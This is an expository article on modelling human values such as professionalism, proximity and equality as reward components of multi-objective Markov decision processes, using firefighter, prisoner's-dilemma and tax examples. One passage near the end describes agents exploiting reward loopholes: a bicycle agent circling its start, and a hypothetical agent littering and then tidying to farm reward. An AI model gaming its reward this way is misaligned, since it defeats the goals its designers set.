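# Encoding several human values as a multi-objective Markov decision process

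## Worlds, values and decision processes

A multi-objective Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent (a person, a robot or a piece of software) that acts one step at a time and receives a separate score for each of its goals at every step. Researchers developed these models for problems with competing goals, such as running a reservoir for both electricity and irrigation. A smaller line of research applies them to human values such as safety, equality or professionalism, which also often compete.

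The running example is a fire spreading through an apartment block. Several residents are still inside, nobody has a reliable floor plan, and the firefighter at the door has not yet prepared the equipment. Safe procedure is to prepare before entering, but going in now would reach the residents sooner. Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, worked out this conflict with members of the Catalan Fire Brigade. The brigade calls the two values professionalism, which means following rules that put firefighter safety ahead of risky tactics, and proximity, which means being responsive to the community the fire affects.

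Each value has a function that scores every possible step in a model of the situation, from −1 for a step that works against the value to +1 for a step that fully serves it. Combining these functions into a vector of rewards turns the model into a multi-objective Markov decision process. Algorithms can then compute every undominated course of action, meaning one that no alternative improves on for one value without doing worse on another. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir set out this construction in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and proved that the undominated courses of action are the same whether the problem is described in terms of values or rewards.

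### The world as a set of transitions

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) models a situation as a world, defined as a labelled transition system (S, A, T), a standard object in computer science. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and T is the set of allowed transitions. Each transition is a triple of a state, an action and the next state, and its label is the name of the action.

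A world with three states can be drawn as three circles joined by arrows. In the first state, *unready*, the firefighter stands outside without equipment and one resident is inside. The second, *ready*, is the same except that the firefighter has the equipment. In the third, *out*, the resident is on the street and the episode is over. An arrow labelled "prepare" runs from *unready* to *ready*. Two arrows labelled "enter" run to *out*, one from *ready* and one from *unready*. These three arrows make up T. A path is a chain of arrows in which each one starts where the previous one ended, so there are two paths from *unready* to *out*, either prepare and then enter, or just enter.

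T contains no information about how likely each result is. If smoke sometimes drives an unready firefighter back, the sketch needs a fourth arrow, labelled "enter", that loops from *unready* back to itself. T then holds two different results for the same action in the same state, without showing which is usual. A state also contains only what the modeller put into it. If the firefighter's fatigue matters, it has to be part of the state, and the number of states grows quickly with such additions. The firefighter model that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built from five features already has 400 states.

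### Rewards, policies and returns

A Markov decision process also has states and actions, but it adds probabilities and rewards. For every state s, action a and possible next state s′, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) measures how good that step is. (In this literature, T stands for a set of arrows in a world and for a table of probabilities in a decision process.) "Markov" means that the probabilities can depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. Such processes go back to operations research in the 1950s and are now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act.

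A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the three-state world, the firefighter has a real choice only in *unready*, so a policy there is a single number, the probability of preparing first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also use policies to advise people, and call these protocols. In a protocol, an action with probability 0 is forbidden, an action with probability 1 is obligatory, and an action with a probability in between is permitted and recommended to a greater or lesser degree.

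One compares policies by adding up the rewards they earn. The usual total multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, the first reward counts in full, the second counts half, and the third a quarter. Over a process that never ends, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 in this case, so the total stays finite. If the world or the policy involves chance, one compares expected totals. With a single reward function, any two policies can be compared, because their totals are either equal or one is larger, and the best policy is one with the largest total.

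The multi-objective version changes one ingredient. Each step now earns a vector of rewards, R = (R₁, …, Rₙ), with one component per objective, and the expected discounted total becomes a vector as well:

v(s) = E[ R at step 0 + γ · R at step 1 + γ² · R at step 2 + … ], starting in s and following the policy.

Textbooks call v a vector value function, but "return vector" is less confusing because "value" here means something like safety or equality. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general definition of a multi-objective Markov decision process, which also includes a probability distribution over starting states.

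Some invented scores show the calculation. Write professionalism first and proximity second, and suppose that preparing earns (0.6, −0.2), entering with equipment earns (0.8, 1) and entering without it earns (−0.6, 1). Take γ = 0.5. The policy "prepare first" then has the return vector

(0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8, −0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = (1.0, 0.3),

while "go straight in" has (−0.6, 1.0). A firefighter who tossed a fair coin between the two would average (0.2, 0.65).

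The discount factor strongly affects the moral evaluation. Preparing reduces the total for proximity by 0.7, but only 0.2 of that comes from the score for preparing. The other 0.5 arises because the rescue happens one step later and therefore counts half as much. With γ = 0.9, the total reduction is only 0.3, even though the view of what proximity requires has not changed.

Hayes and colleagues object to replacing the reward vector with a single reward fixed in advance, say by adding the two scores, because this leaves engineers guessing at trade-offs that other people should make and discards information. Their example is a robot that smashes a vase. When asked why it did not swerve, a robot with a single reward can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate rewards, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance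 of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute the estimate, or accept it and reply that saving the vase was worth such a small risk to the dog.

### Comparing vectors

When the scores are kept separate, "best" loses its ordinary meaning, but policies can still be compared by Pareto dominance. One return vector dominates another if it is at least as high in every component and strictly higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or undominated, if no other policy's return vector dominates its own. The undominated policies form the Pareto front.

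Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with the vectors (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3). The first is dominated because both of the others are higher on each component. Neither (7, 2) nor (6, 3) dominates the other, since (7, 2) is higher on the first component and (6, 3) is higher on the second, so both are undominated. The firefighter's vectors (1.0, 0.3) and (−0.6, 1.0) are also undominated, as is the vector for the coin toss. Every probability of preparing first yields a different undominated vector in that world, so even three states can produce an infinite Pareto front when policies may be random.

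In their background section, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues loosely describe a policy as Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it "on all objectives". Read literally, this would count a policy with value vector (7, 1) as Pareto-optimal even when another achieves (7, 2), because the second is no better on the first objective. They then remark that any policy optimal for at least one objective is Pareto-optimal, which holds without exception only on this literal reading. The standard strict definition, which they use formally for protocols, excludes (7, 1) even if 7 is the highest achievable value on the first objective, because (7, 2) matches it there and is better on the second.

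To choose one vector from the front, someone has to supply a scalarisation, a function that turns each vector into one number. A weighted sum is the simplest kind. With equal weights, (7, 2) and (6, 3) tie at 9. Doubling the first weight puts (7, 2) ahead by 16 to 15, while doubling the second puts (6, 3) ahead by 12 to 11. No positive weights give (5, 0) the highest score.

### A value, its grounding and its importance

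In everyday speech, "my values" can mean the names of things a person cares about, what those names require in practice, or how the person ranks them. Formal work needs to keep these meanings separate. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) treats a value as only a label, such as "fairness". Its meaning in a particular domain comes from its grounding, a function that scores how far each option promotes or demotes the value. A value system is a particular person's or group's order of preference over the options, given those scores and the relative importance of the values to them.

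In the paper's example, a driver chooses between two routes. Efficiency is measured by travel time and sustainability by fuel use, and both scores are negative because using less is better. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, and so takes the highway. Sustainability decides the choice despite its lower weight, because the highway saves a lot of fuel and loses little time. A driver who ranked efficiency strictly first would take the city route.

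The same researchers warn that the result depends on the units. Measuring fuel in a unit twice as large shrinks the sustainability scores to −1.0 and −0.6. The same two-to-one weights then give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, so the choice flips from the highway to the city. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until the grounding is fixed.

Two people's weights are therefore comparable only if they share a grounding. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that members of a society nearly agree on what the values mean and differ over how much each one matters. They cite medicine as a field with that kind of agreement. The assumption is convenient but will sometimes fail. One colleague may take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while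 another takes it to mean an equal division of the workload, and adjusting the weights will not reconcile them. Differences of emphasis are easier to handle. Many fire services in Ecuador have traditionally praised self-sacrifice, as Osman and colleagues report, whereas the Catalan brigade makes firefighter safety a core value. Crews from the two services could agree on every score in the three-state world and still choose different actions at the door because they weight the values differently.

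### Where the idea came from

Sierra and colleagues first presented their formal model at a 2019 workshop on responsible AI agents and posted it online in 2021. They defined a value through preferences between states of the world. Someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both receive the same pay, and a number from −1 to 1 expresses how strongly. They started from the consequentialist view that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions aligned with it. The later firefighter scores differ because they rate the action in its context, not its result. Sierra and colleagues built the model to judge norms, such as a tax rule, by whether the steps they allow lead on average to preferred states.

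That works for one value at a time. For several values, Sierra and colleagues showed where a function for combining them would go. They observed that with a plain average, averaging over values and then over people gives the same answer as the reverse order, which may not be true of other functions. They left to future work the choice of function and the effect of their simplifying assumption that all transitions are equally likely.

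*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra) later automated the search for norms that serve a value and added tools for checking whether several values are compatible under the same norms. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) drew on social psychology to represent values themselves. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) applied multi-objective reinforcement learning to moral value alignment in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

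*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* brought the two lines of research together. Two of its three authors, Osman and Sabater-Mir, had worked on the original model. The three did not supply the missing combining function, and they regard a perfect one as hard to define. They assumed only that the function, whatever it is, ranks a protocol above any protocol it Pareto-dominates. This assumption is enough to discard the dominated protocols by computation, and the organisation's decision-makers choose among the rest.

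## Scoring a transition against one value

The rest of the construction depends on the score that a transition receives for a single value. Researchers have defined this score in three ways, which differ in what the score may depend on.

### What a score can depend on

Sierra and colleagues write an agent's preference between two states, with respect to a particular value, as Prf(s, s′). It is positive when the agent prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. Only properties that bear on the value should affect the score. For equality between men and women, equal parental leave is relevant, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not.

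Prf takes a pair of states as input, but not the action that connects them. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to agree to an operation. The doctor can describe the risks truthfully or lie about them, and the patient signs the consent form either way. If a state records only the patient's condition and the signature, telling the truth and lying both lead from the same s to the same s′, so they get the same score for every value, including honesty. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, point out that values can concern procedures as well as outcomes, and a score on pairs of states does not capture the procedure.

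In *Bridging the Gap*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore add the action to the function, making it align(s, a, s′, V). A step that does not affect the value V scores 0. The lie can now score −1 for honesty and the truth +1. Their firefighter model uses the old state, the action and the new state. For professionalism, aggressive fire suppression scores 0.6 with the equipment ready and 0.3 without it, while ordinary containment scores 0.8. Any step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1.

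The action matters more when scoring some values than others. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) divides the four standard principles of medical ethics on this basis. Beneficence (doing the patient good) and non-maleficence (doing no harm) depend on consequences, so a function can compare the patient's condition before and after treatment and ignore what the doctor did. Autonomy and justice involve duties, so the action itself matters. For example, cheating a patient violates autonomy whatever the outcome. In one of the paper's cases, a seriously ill 73-year-old received an abdominal catheter. The doctors did not consider it useful but wanted to make the patient more comfortable. They judged that it promoted autonomy and beneficence and demoted non-maleficence and justice.

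A modeller who prefers Prf can still account for the lie by enlarging the state. If s′ records that the doctor deceived the patient, the two steps end in different states and can score differently. In general, if every state records the action that led to it, a score on pairs of states can reproduce any score on transitions. This makes the model larger, with up to as many copies of each state as there are actions. The choice between Prf and align is therefore partly about where the model records the action, but it also determines whether a past lie counts as a lasting fact about the world.

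The remaining definition is a reward R(s, a), which depends on the old state and the action but not on the result. In their 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built it from two parts to separate moral requirements from actions that are praiseworthy but not required. Each violation of a norm scores −1, whether the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. A praiseworthy action scores up to +1. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. Taking it to a bin scores +1 for civility, and throwing it at another agent scores −1. Throwing it aside where it hits nobody is permitted and scores 0.

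This reward does not treat praise and blame symmetrically. A blameworthy but permitted action also scores 0, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did not want to restrict the agent any further. An action that violates two norms scores −2, which is outside the usual range. Praise can also cancel out a penalty. An agent that neglects an obligation in order to do something highly praiseworthy scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as for a neutral action. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that maximising the reward produces ethical behaviour, but only by assuming that some policy violates no norm and also earns the most praise possible. Sileno and Zurek avoid the cancellation by treating norms as constraints. The agent first rules out forbidden actions, then looks for the highest value score among the rest.

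Because R(s, a) ignores the result, a truthful explanation gets the same score whether the patient then signs or refuses. In *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025) calculate R(s, a) as the expected value of align over the possible next states. If entering a building scores +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, its expected score is 0.4. The average does not show which result occurred, but using it leaves every policy's expected total unchanged.

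### Four formulas for equality

People who agree on what a score may depend on can still write very different formulas for a value such as "equality". Sierra and colleagues showed this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players α and β each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 9 and the other earns nothing. A state consists of the two running totals, x for α and y for β.

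The study compared four formulas that α might use to score a round for equality. They can be described in terms of gap and growth. The gap is the difference between the two players' totals divided by the larger total. A player's growth is the share of their new total that comes from the latest round. The table applies the formulas to a round that starts with both players on 6.

| Formula | Score for α | Both cooperate | Only α defects | Only β defects |
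|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | old gap − new gap | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Shared growth | (1 − new gap) × α's growth | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Lead | half of α's growth − half of β's growth | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Own growth | α's growth | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |

When only α defects, the score for "equality" ranges from −0.60 to +0.60. Own growth measures plain self-interest, as Sierra and colleagues present it. The lead formula does not match their description of it as a preference for personal gain only when equality does not fall, since α scores 0.30 for a defection that widens the gap from 0 to 60%. The formula gives α a higher score for growing faster than β.

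Sierra and colleagues then used these formulas to judge three tax norms: no tax, a flat tax that took a third of every gain, and an incremental tax that took 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from a gain of 3. They averaged the scores over 20,000 sampled paths of 10 rounds, in which the players chose at random among the actions open to them.

The best norm depended on the formula. When α always cooperated and β chose at random, the incremental tax came first on the gap formula and last on own growth, while all three norms tied on shared growth and lead. When β always defected and α chose at random, the incremental tax came first on gap, shared growth and lead. When both players chose at random, the norms tied on every formula. It is odd that the incremental tax came first on any formula, because it leaves two cooperating players with 3 each, the same amount they would have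 earned by both defecting.

Under the gap formula, the flat tax always tied with no tax, because it multiplies both totals by two thirds, which does not change the gap. Own growth is also a ratio, so it should give a tie too if the players start with nothing. However, Sierra and colleagues report that own growth put no tax ahead of the flat tax when α always cooperated. That ordering would make sense if the players began with some money.

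### When a score is a change in quality

The gap formula has a special structure. Give each state s a quality Φ(s), in this case minus the gap, and the score for a step is simply the change in quality, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the scores add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every quality between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.

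In a game where α always cooperates and β defects in exactly five of the ten rounds, they finish with 30 and 75 without tax, a gap of 0.600. With the incremental tax they finish with 15 and 35, a gap of 0.571. Since the players start out equal, the average score per round depends only on the last state. It is −0.060 without tax and −0.057 with the incremental tax, so the incremental tax scores 0.003 higher on a scale from −1 to +1.

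Montes and Sierra explicitly took the same approach in their work on designing norms, where they scored only the last state of each path. For paths that share a starting state, this ranks norms as the telescoped sum does. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (2020), an earlier paper on the prisoner's dilemma, they instead scored the state after every round, using 1 − 2|x′ − y′|/(x′ + y′) for equality, where x′ and y′ are the new totals. Two players who stay equal then score +1 in every round, whereas the gap formula gives them 0. If only α defects when the totals are (6, 6), the score is +0.14 instead of −0.60, because the new state is still closer to equality than to complete inequality. These scores do not cancel across rounds, so the total depends on how long an inequality lasts.

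Discounting changes the result for scores based on change as well. The discounted total is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Φ(s₀) appears only once, with a minus sign. Φ(s₁) appears with weight 1 when the agent arrives in s₁ and with weight −γ when the agent leaves it, which makes 1 − γ altogether. Φ(s₂) appears with weights γ and −γ², which makes γ(1 − γ). Continuing in this way gives

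total = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The weights on the later states add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the quality of all those states, minus the quality at the start. If the episode ends, its last state counts as lasting forever.

Suppose a reform raises quality from 0.2 to 0.8 and the discount factor γ is 0.5. An immediate, permanent reform earns 0.6. The same reform one step later earns 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An immediate reform that the next government repeals after one step earns 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3. With this discount factor, the delayed reform and the repealed one therefore score the same. Without discounting, the delayed reform would earn 0.6 and the repealed one 0.

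A small change to the formula would stop the value from influencing the choice of policy. If a modeller discounts the new state within each step and scores γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), everything after the start cancels, and in a process that never ends every policy earns exactly −Φ(s₀). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied such scores as hints for learning programs in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and proved that adding them to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) proved the same of the Pareto front in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. This invariance is useful for a hint, but if such a score were the only one for equality, all policies would tie on equality.

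Scores for actions need not telescope. In the three-state fire, preparing first and going straight in both lead from *unready* to *out*. Without discounting, the invented scores for professionalism total 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for preparing first and −0.6 for going straight in. Scores based on changes in state quality would give both paths the same total, so no choice of Φ can reproduce these scores. This dependence on the path suits a value that concerns how the firefighter works and not just whether the resident gets out.

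This freedom lets an agent gain reward by following a path back to its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The 2022 reward for praiseworthy actions has a similar gap because it does not penalise actions that are blameworthy but permitted. If a model let an agent drop litter without breaking a norm and then receive +1 for putting it in a bin, the agent would maximise its civility reward by repeatedly littering and tidying up. Scoring the littering at −1 would cancel the gain.

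### What the range from −1 to +1 fixes

Both Prf and align run from −1 to +1, which limits how much a single step can count, and 0 is neutral. Whether a step scores above or below 0 can change which plan scores higher. In the three-state world, preparing scores −0.2 for proximity and entering scores 1, so without discounting "prepare first" totals 0.8 and "go straight in" totals 1. If the modeller instead considers preparation slightly helpful to the community and scores it +0.2, "prepare first" totals 1.2 and scores higher, even though preparing still ranks below entering and both scores are still within the range. Adding scores over several steps therefore requires a meaningful zero and meaningful distances, not just an ordering of steps from worst to best.

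Montes and Sierra also argued for the range because a bounded scale makes it easier to compare values. With unbounded scores, they argued, it would be hard to establish which value a set of norms promotes more strongly. Their own tax model shows that the bounds help little. It has 200 people, 10 of whom try to evade taxes, with starting wealth drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. Fairness means that evaders end up poor, and its score is twice the share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth, minus 1.

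Before anyone has paid or evaded any tax, the Gini index is about 1/3, so equality scores about +0.33. About a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth by chance, so fairness scores about −0.6. The scores differ because the designers placed the neutral points at a Gini index of 0.5 and at half of the evaders being in the poorest fifth, so the gap is not evidence that this society serves equality better than fairness. If the designers had counted evaders in the poorest two fifths instead, fairness would start at about −0.2 with everyone's wealth unchanged.

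Two scales with the same endpoints can still have different units, just as two exams marked out of 100 can differ in difficulty. Someone would still have to judge whether moving from 0 to 0.5 on equality matters as much as the same move on fairness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let the score of a state and action be any real number. Sileno and Zurek note that judgements about values need not be numerical, since people may only be able to say that some alternatives are better than others and leave the rest unranked.

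Pareto dominance does not require a common unit because it compares equality only with equality and fairness only with fairness. So halving every fairness score does not change which policies are undominated.

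## From scored transitions to a multi-objective process

Once each value has an alignment function, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues turn the scored world into a multi-objective Markov decision process (Lemma 1). The lemma only matches up parts that already correspond. Their equivalence result, Theorem 1, also needs a rule for combining the scores along a path, and they chose a different rule from the one Sierra and colleagues had used.

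### Assembling the process

Lemma 1 takes a world (S, A, T) and values V₁ to Vₙ, and forms the tuple

⟨S, A, T, align(·, V₁), …, align(·, Vₙ)⟩,

where the dot stands for a transition. The states and actions carry over unchanged, and the actions available in a state are those with an arrow leaving it. The set of arrows becomes a table of probabilities. A missing arrow gets probability 0, and an arrow that is the only possible result of its action gets probability 1. If an action can have several results, the modeller has to supply the probabilities, which the lemma assumes to have the Markov property.

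Fixing the value V in align(s, a, s′, V) gives a function of a state, an action and a next state, which can be used directly as a reward component. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also encode separate values as the components of a reward vector.

For the three-state fire, with the same invented scores, the process looks like this:

| Transition | Probability | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
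| *unready*, prepare, *ready* | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| *unready*, enter, *out* | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| *ready*, enter, *out* | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| *out*, stay, *out* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The modeller adds the last row, a loop at *out* that scores 0 for every value. The loop is needed because returns add up rewards over an endless run of steps, and no arrow leaves *out* in the original drawing.

The tuple contains neither a discount factor nor a starting state. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) includes both in its definition of the process. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduce them later, when they compare protocols from one state. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) instead compares policies by their returns over a distribution of starting states, which lets a gain from one starting state offset a loss from another.

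The lemma is not specific to human values. It would work equally well for a reservoir's electricity and irrigation, because rescaling each reward to the range from −1 to +1 leaves the undominated policies unchanged. One column of the table is a score for professionalism only because of the grounding, which people have to settle before the lemma applies.

### Scoring paths and protocols

Write x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the scores that the successive steps of a path receive for one value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define the path's alignment with that value as

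(1 − γ) × [x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …].

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.5, the first step has weight 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The result is a weighted average of the scores and therefore stays between −1 and +1. (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write "between 0 and 1", but a path on which every step scores −1 has an alignment of −1.)

Another way to interpret these weights comes from *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021), which explains that discounting by γ is equivalent to adding up undiscounted rewards in a process that has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step. A path's alignment is then the expected score of the last step before the process stops. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use γ = 0.7 in their firefighter example, which corresponds to a 30% chance of stopping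 after each step and an average of about 3.3 steps. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant chance of stopping may be inaccurate if the end depends on states or actions. This applies to a rescue, which ends when the building is empty and the fire is out, or when the firefighter is incapacitated.

A protocol usually allows several paths. Its alignment from a state s is the average of their alignments, weighted by how likely each path is under the protocol:

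alignment of π from s = sum over all paths p from s of P(p | π) × alignment of p.

To find P(p | π), one goes along the path and multiplies the probability of each action under the protocol by the probability of the result that followed. Suppose the firefighter in *unready* prepares first with probability q. The path through *ready* then has probability q, and the direct path has probability 1 − q. With γ = 0.5, the path through *ready* has an alignment of ½ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.8 = 0.5 with professionalism and ½ × (−0.2) + ¼ × 1 = 0.15 with proximity. The direct path has (−0.3, 0.5). The protocol's alignment is therefore

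(−0.3 + 0.8q, 0.5 − 0.35q).

The sum over paths may not work when paths never end. If an agent tosses a fair coin at every step forever, each path has probability 0, so adding up the paths gives nothing useful. The solution is to assign probabilities to sets of paths. Dewanto and Gallagher cite the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which guarantees that this is possible. The alignment of a protocol is then an ordinary expected value.

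The same number can also be written without paths. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) includes a short proof that the normalised discounted return equals the sum of all step rewards, each multiplied by the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that step. A protocol therefore affects its alignment only through these frequencies. Under "prepare first" with γ = 0.5, preparing has a frequency of 1/2, entering with equipment 1/4, and the loop at *out* the remaining 1/4.

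### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 holds for any discount factor below 1. It states that a protocol is Pareto-optimal in the world if and only if it is a Pareto-optimal policy of the associated process. The proof is a chain of equalities for one value at a time:

alignment of π from s

= sum over paths p from s of P(p | π) × alignment of p

= E[ (1 − γ) × (x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …) ], starting in s and following π

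= (1 − γ) × v(s).

The first equality is the definition of protocol alignment. The second substitutes the definition of path alignment and writes the probability-weighted sum as an expected value. The third moves the constant 1 − γ outside the expectation. By Lemma 1, the scores x₀, x₁ and so on are the rewards of the process, so the expression left inside is the definition of the return v(s).

A policy that dominates another in returns also dominates it in alignment, because 1 − γ is positive and the same for every value. If one policy's return for professionalism is higher than another's by d, its alignment is higher by (1 − γ)d. Policies therefore rank the same on both scales, whether they are compared on a single value or on a weighted sum. A fixed minimum, however, must be converted. When γ = 0.5, an organisation that requires an alignment of at least 0.4 with professionalism requires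 a return of at least 0.8.

The theorem also requires protocols and policies to be the same objects, which the definitions do not quite ensure. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a protocol as a degree of recommendation between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and do not require the degrees in a state to add up to 1. A protocol could therefore recommend preparation to degree 0.9 and entry to degree 0.8, but no policy has those probabilities. The proof works because they later interpret the degree as the probability that someone following the protocol takes the action, so the degrees in each state must add up to 1.

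It follows as a corollary that alignment equals 1 − γ times the return for every protocol, value and starting state. Any standard method for evaluating a policy can therefore evaluate a protocol. One can simulate many runs and average their discounted totals, or work backwards with the Bellman equation. In that equation, the return from a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the return from the state that follows. Roijers and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation relies on the return being a sum. In the fire example, "prepare first" has a return of (1.0, 0.3) at γ = 0.5, and multiplying it by 1 − γ = 0.5 gives the alignment (0.5, 0.15) found above.

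### How much the definition contributes

The theorem is correct, but it follows largely from the definition of alignment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defined alignment as an expected discounted sum, which is what a return is, apart from the constant factor. They present the result as a proof that current formal models of value alignment are compatible with multi-objective reinforcement learning. That is true of the new measure, but the theorem does not show that the measure of Sierra and colleagues selects the same protocols, and in general the two measures do not.

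Sierra and colleagues applied a norm to the world, collected every transition on every path that remained, and took the plain average of their scores. The table compares this average with the new measure in the three-state fire example, for paths that run from *unready* to *out*. Each pair lists professionalism first.

| Rule in *unready* | Plain average | New measure, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing is obligatory | (0.70, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.15) |
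| Entering is obligatory | (−0.60, 1.00) | (−0.30, 0.50) |
| Either is allowed | (0.27, 0.60) | depends on q |

When either action is allowed, the plain average is the same for a crew that almost always prepares as for one that almost never does. The new measure differs between the two because it gives little weight to paths the firefighter rarely takes. Sierra and colleagues had suggested giving improbable paths less weight if the probabilities were known.

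On timing it goes the opposite way. Sierra and colleagues remarked that one might want to give states in the distant future more weight than those in the near future, whereas discounting always gives them less. The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose an "early" plan scores 1, 0 and 0 for some value over three steps, and a "late" plan scores 0, 0.6 and 0.6. Their plain averages are 0.33 and 0.40, so the late plan is better. With γ = 0.5 their alignments are

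early: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

late: 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.225,

and the early plan is better by a wide margin. If the two plans tie on every other value, each measure leaves only one of them undominated, and the two measures disagree about which. The theorem holds throughout, because it refers only to protocols that are Pareto-optimal under the discounted measure.

The late plan scores higher than the early one once γ exceeds about 0.88. More generally, Dewanto and Gallagher explain that when a process has finitely many states and actions and a single reward, some policy remains optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. They consider discounting problematic where nothing in the environment gives a reason for it, and recommend using the long-run average reward instead.

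On an endless path, a discount factor γ near 1 brings the alignment close to the plain average because the weights fall off more and more slowly, as Hong and Tewari (2025) explain in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*. On a path that ends, however, it may not, because the zeros that follow the last step also enter the average. For example, a single step that scores 1 has a plain average of 1, and three steps that score 0.5 each have a plain average of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, their alignments are 0.10 and about 0.14, so the longer path ranks higher. As γ approaches 1, both alignments shrink towards 0. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use γ = 1 as a label for the plain average of a finite path, but their discounted formula does not approach that average.

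A definition without discounting could also have led to a theorem. If every path has the same length, as in the tax simulations of Sierra and colleagues, the average score weighted by the policy is the undiscounted return divided by that length, and the same proof works. For paths that never end, the long-run average reward would work. A plain average over paths of different lengths is harder to handle because the weight of a step then depends on how many steps remain.

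### Norms as probabilities

Organisations usually write their protocols as lists of norms, each of which makes one action forbidden, permitted or obligatory in one state. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues translate these norms into the probabilities of a protocol, and use "permitted" only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

Their use of "permitted" is narrower than usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which whatever is obligatory is also permissible, and an action that is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional. On that usage, an action with any probability above 0 is permissible, and one with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is optional. The traditional scheme also rules out conflicting obligations. So does the translation, because two obligatory actions in the same state would each need probability 1,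 for a total of 2. A fire service whose rules oblige the firefighter both to prepare now and to enter now therefore has no protocol in this sense.

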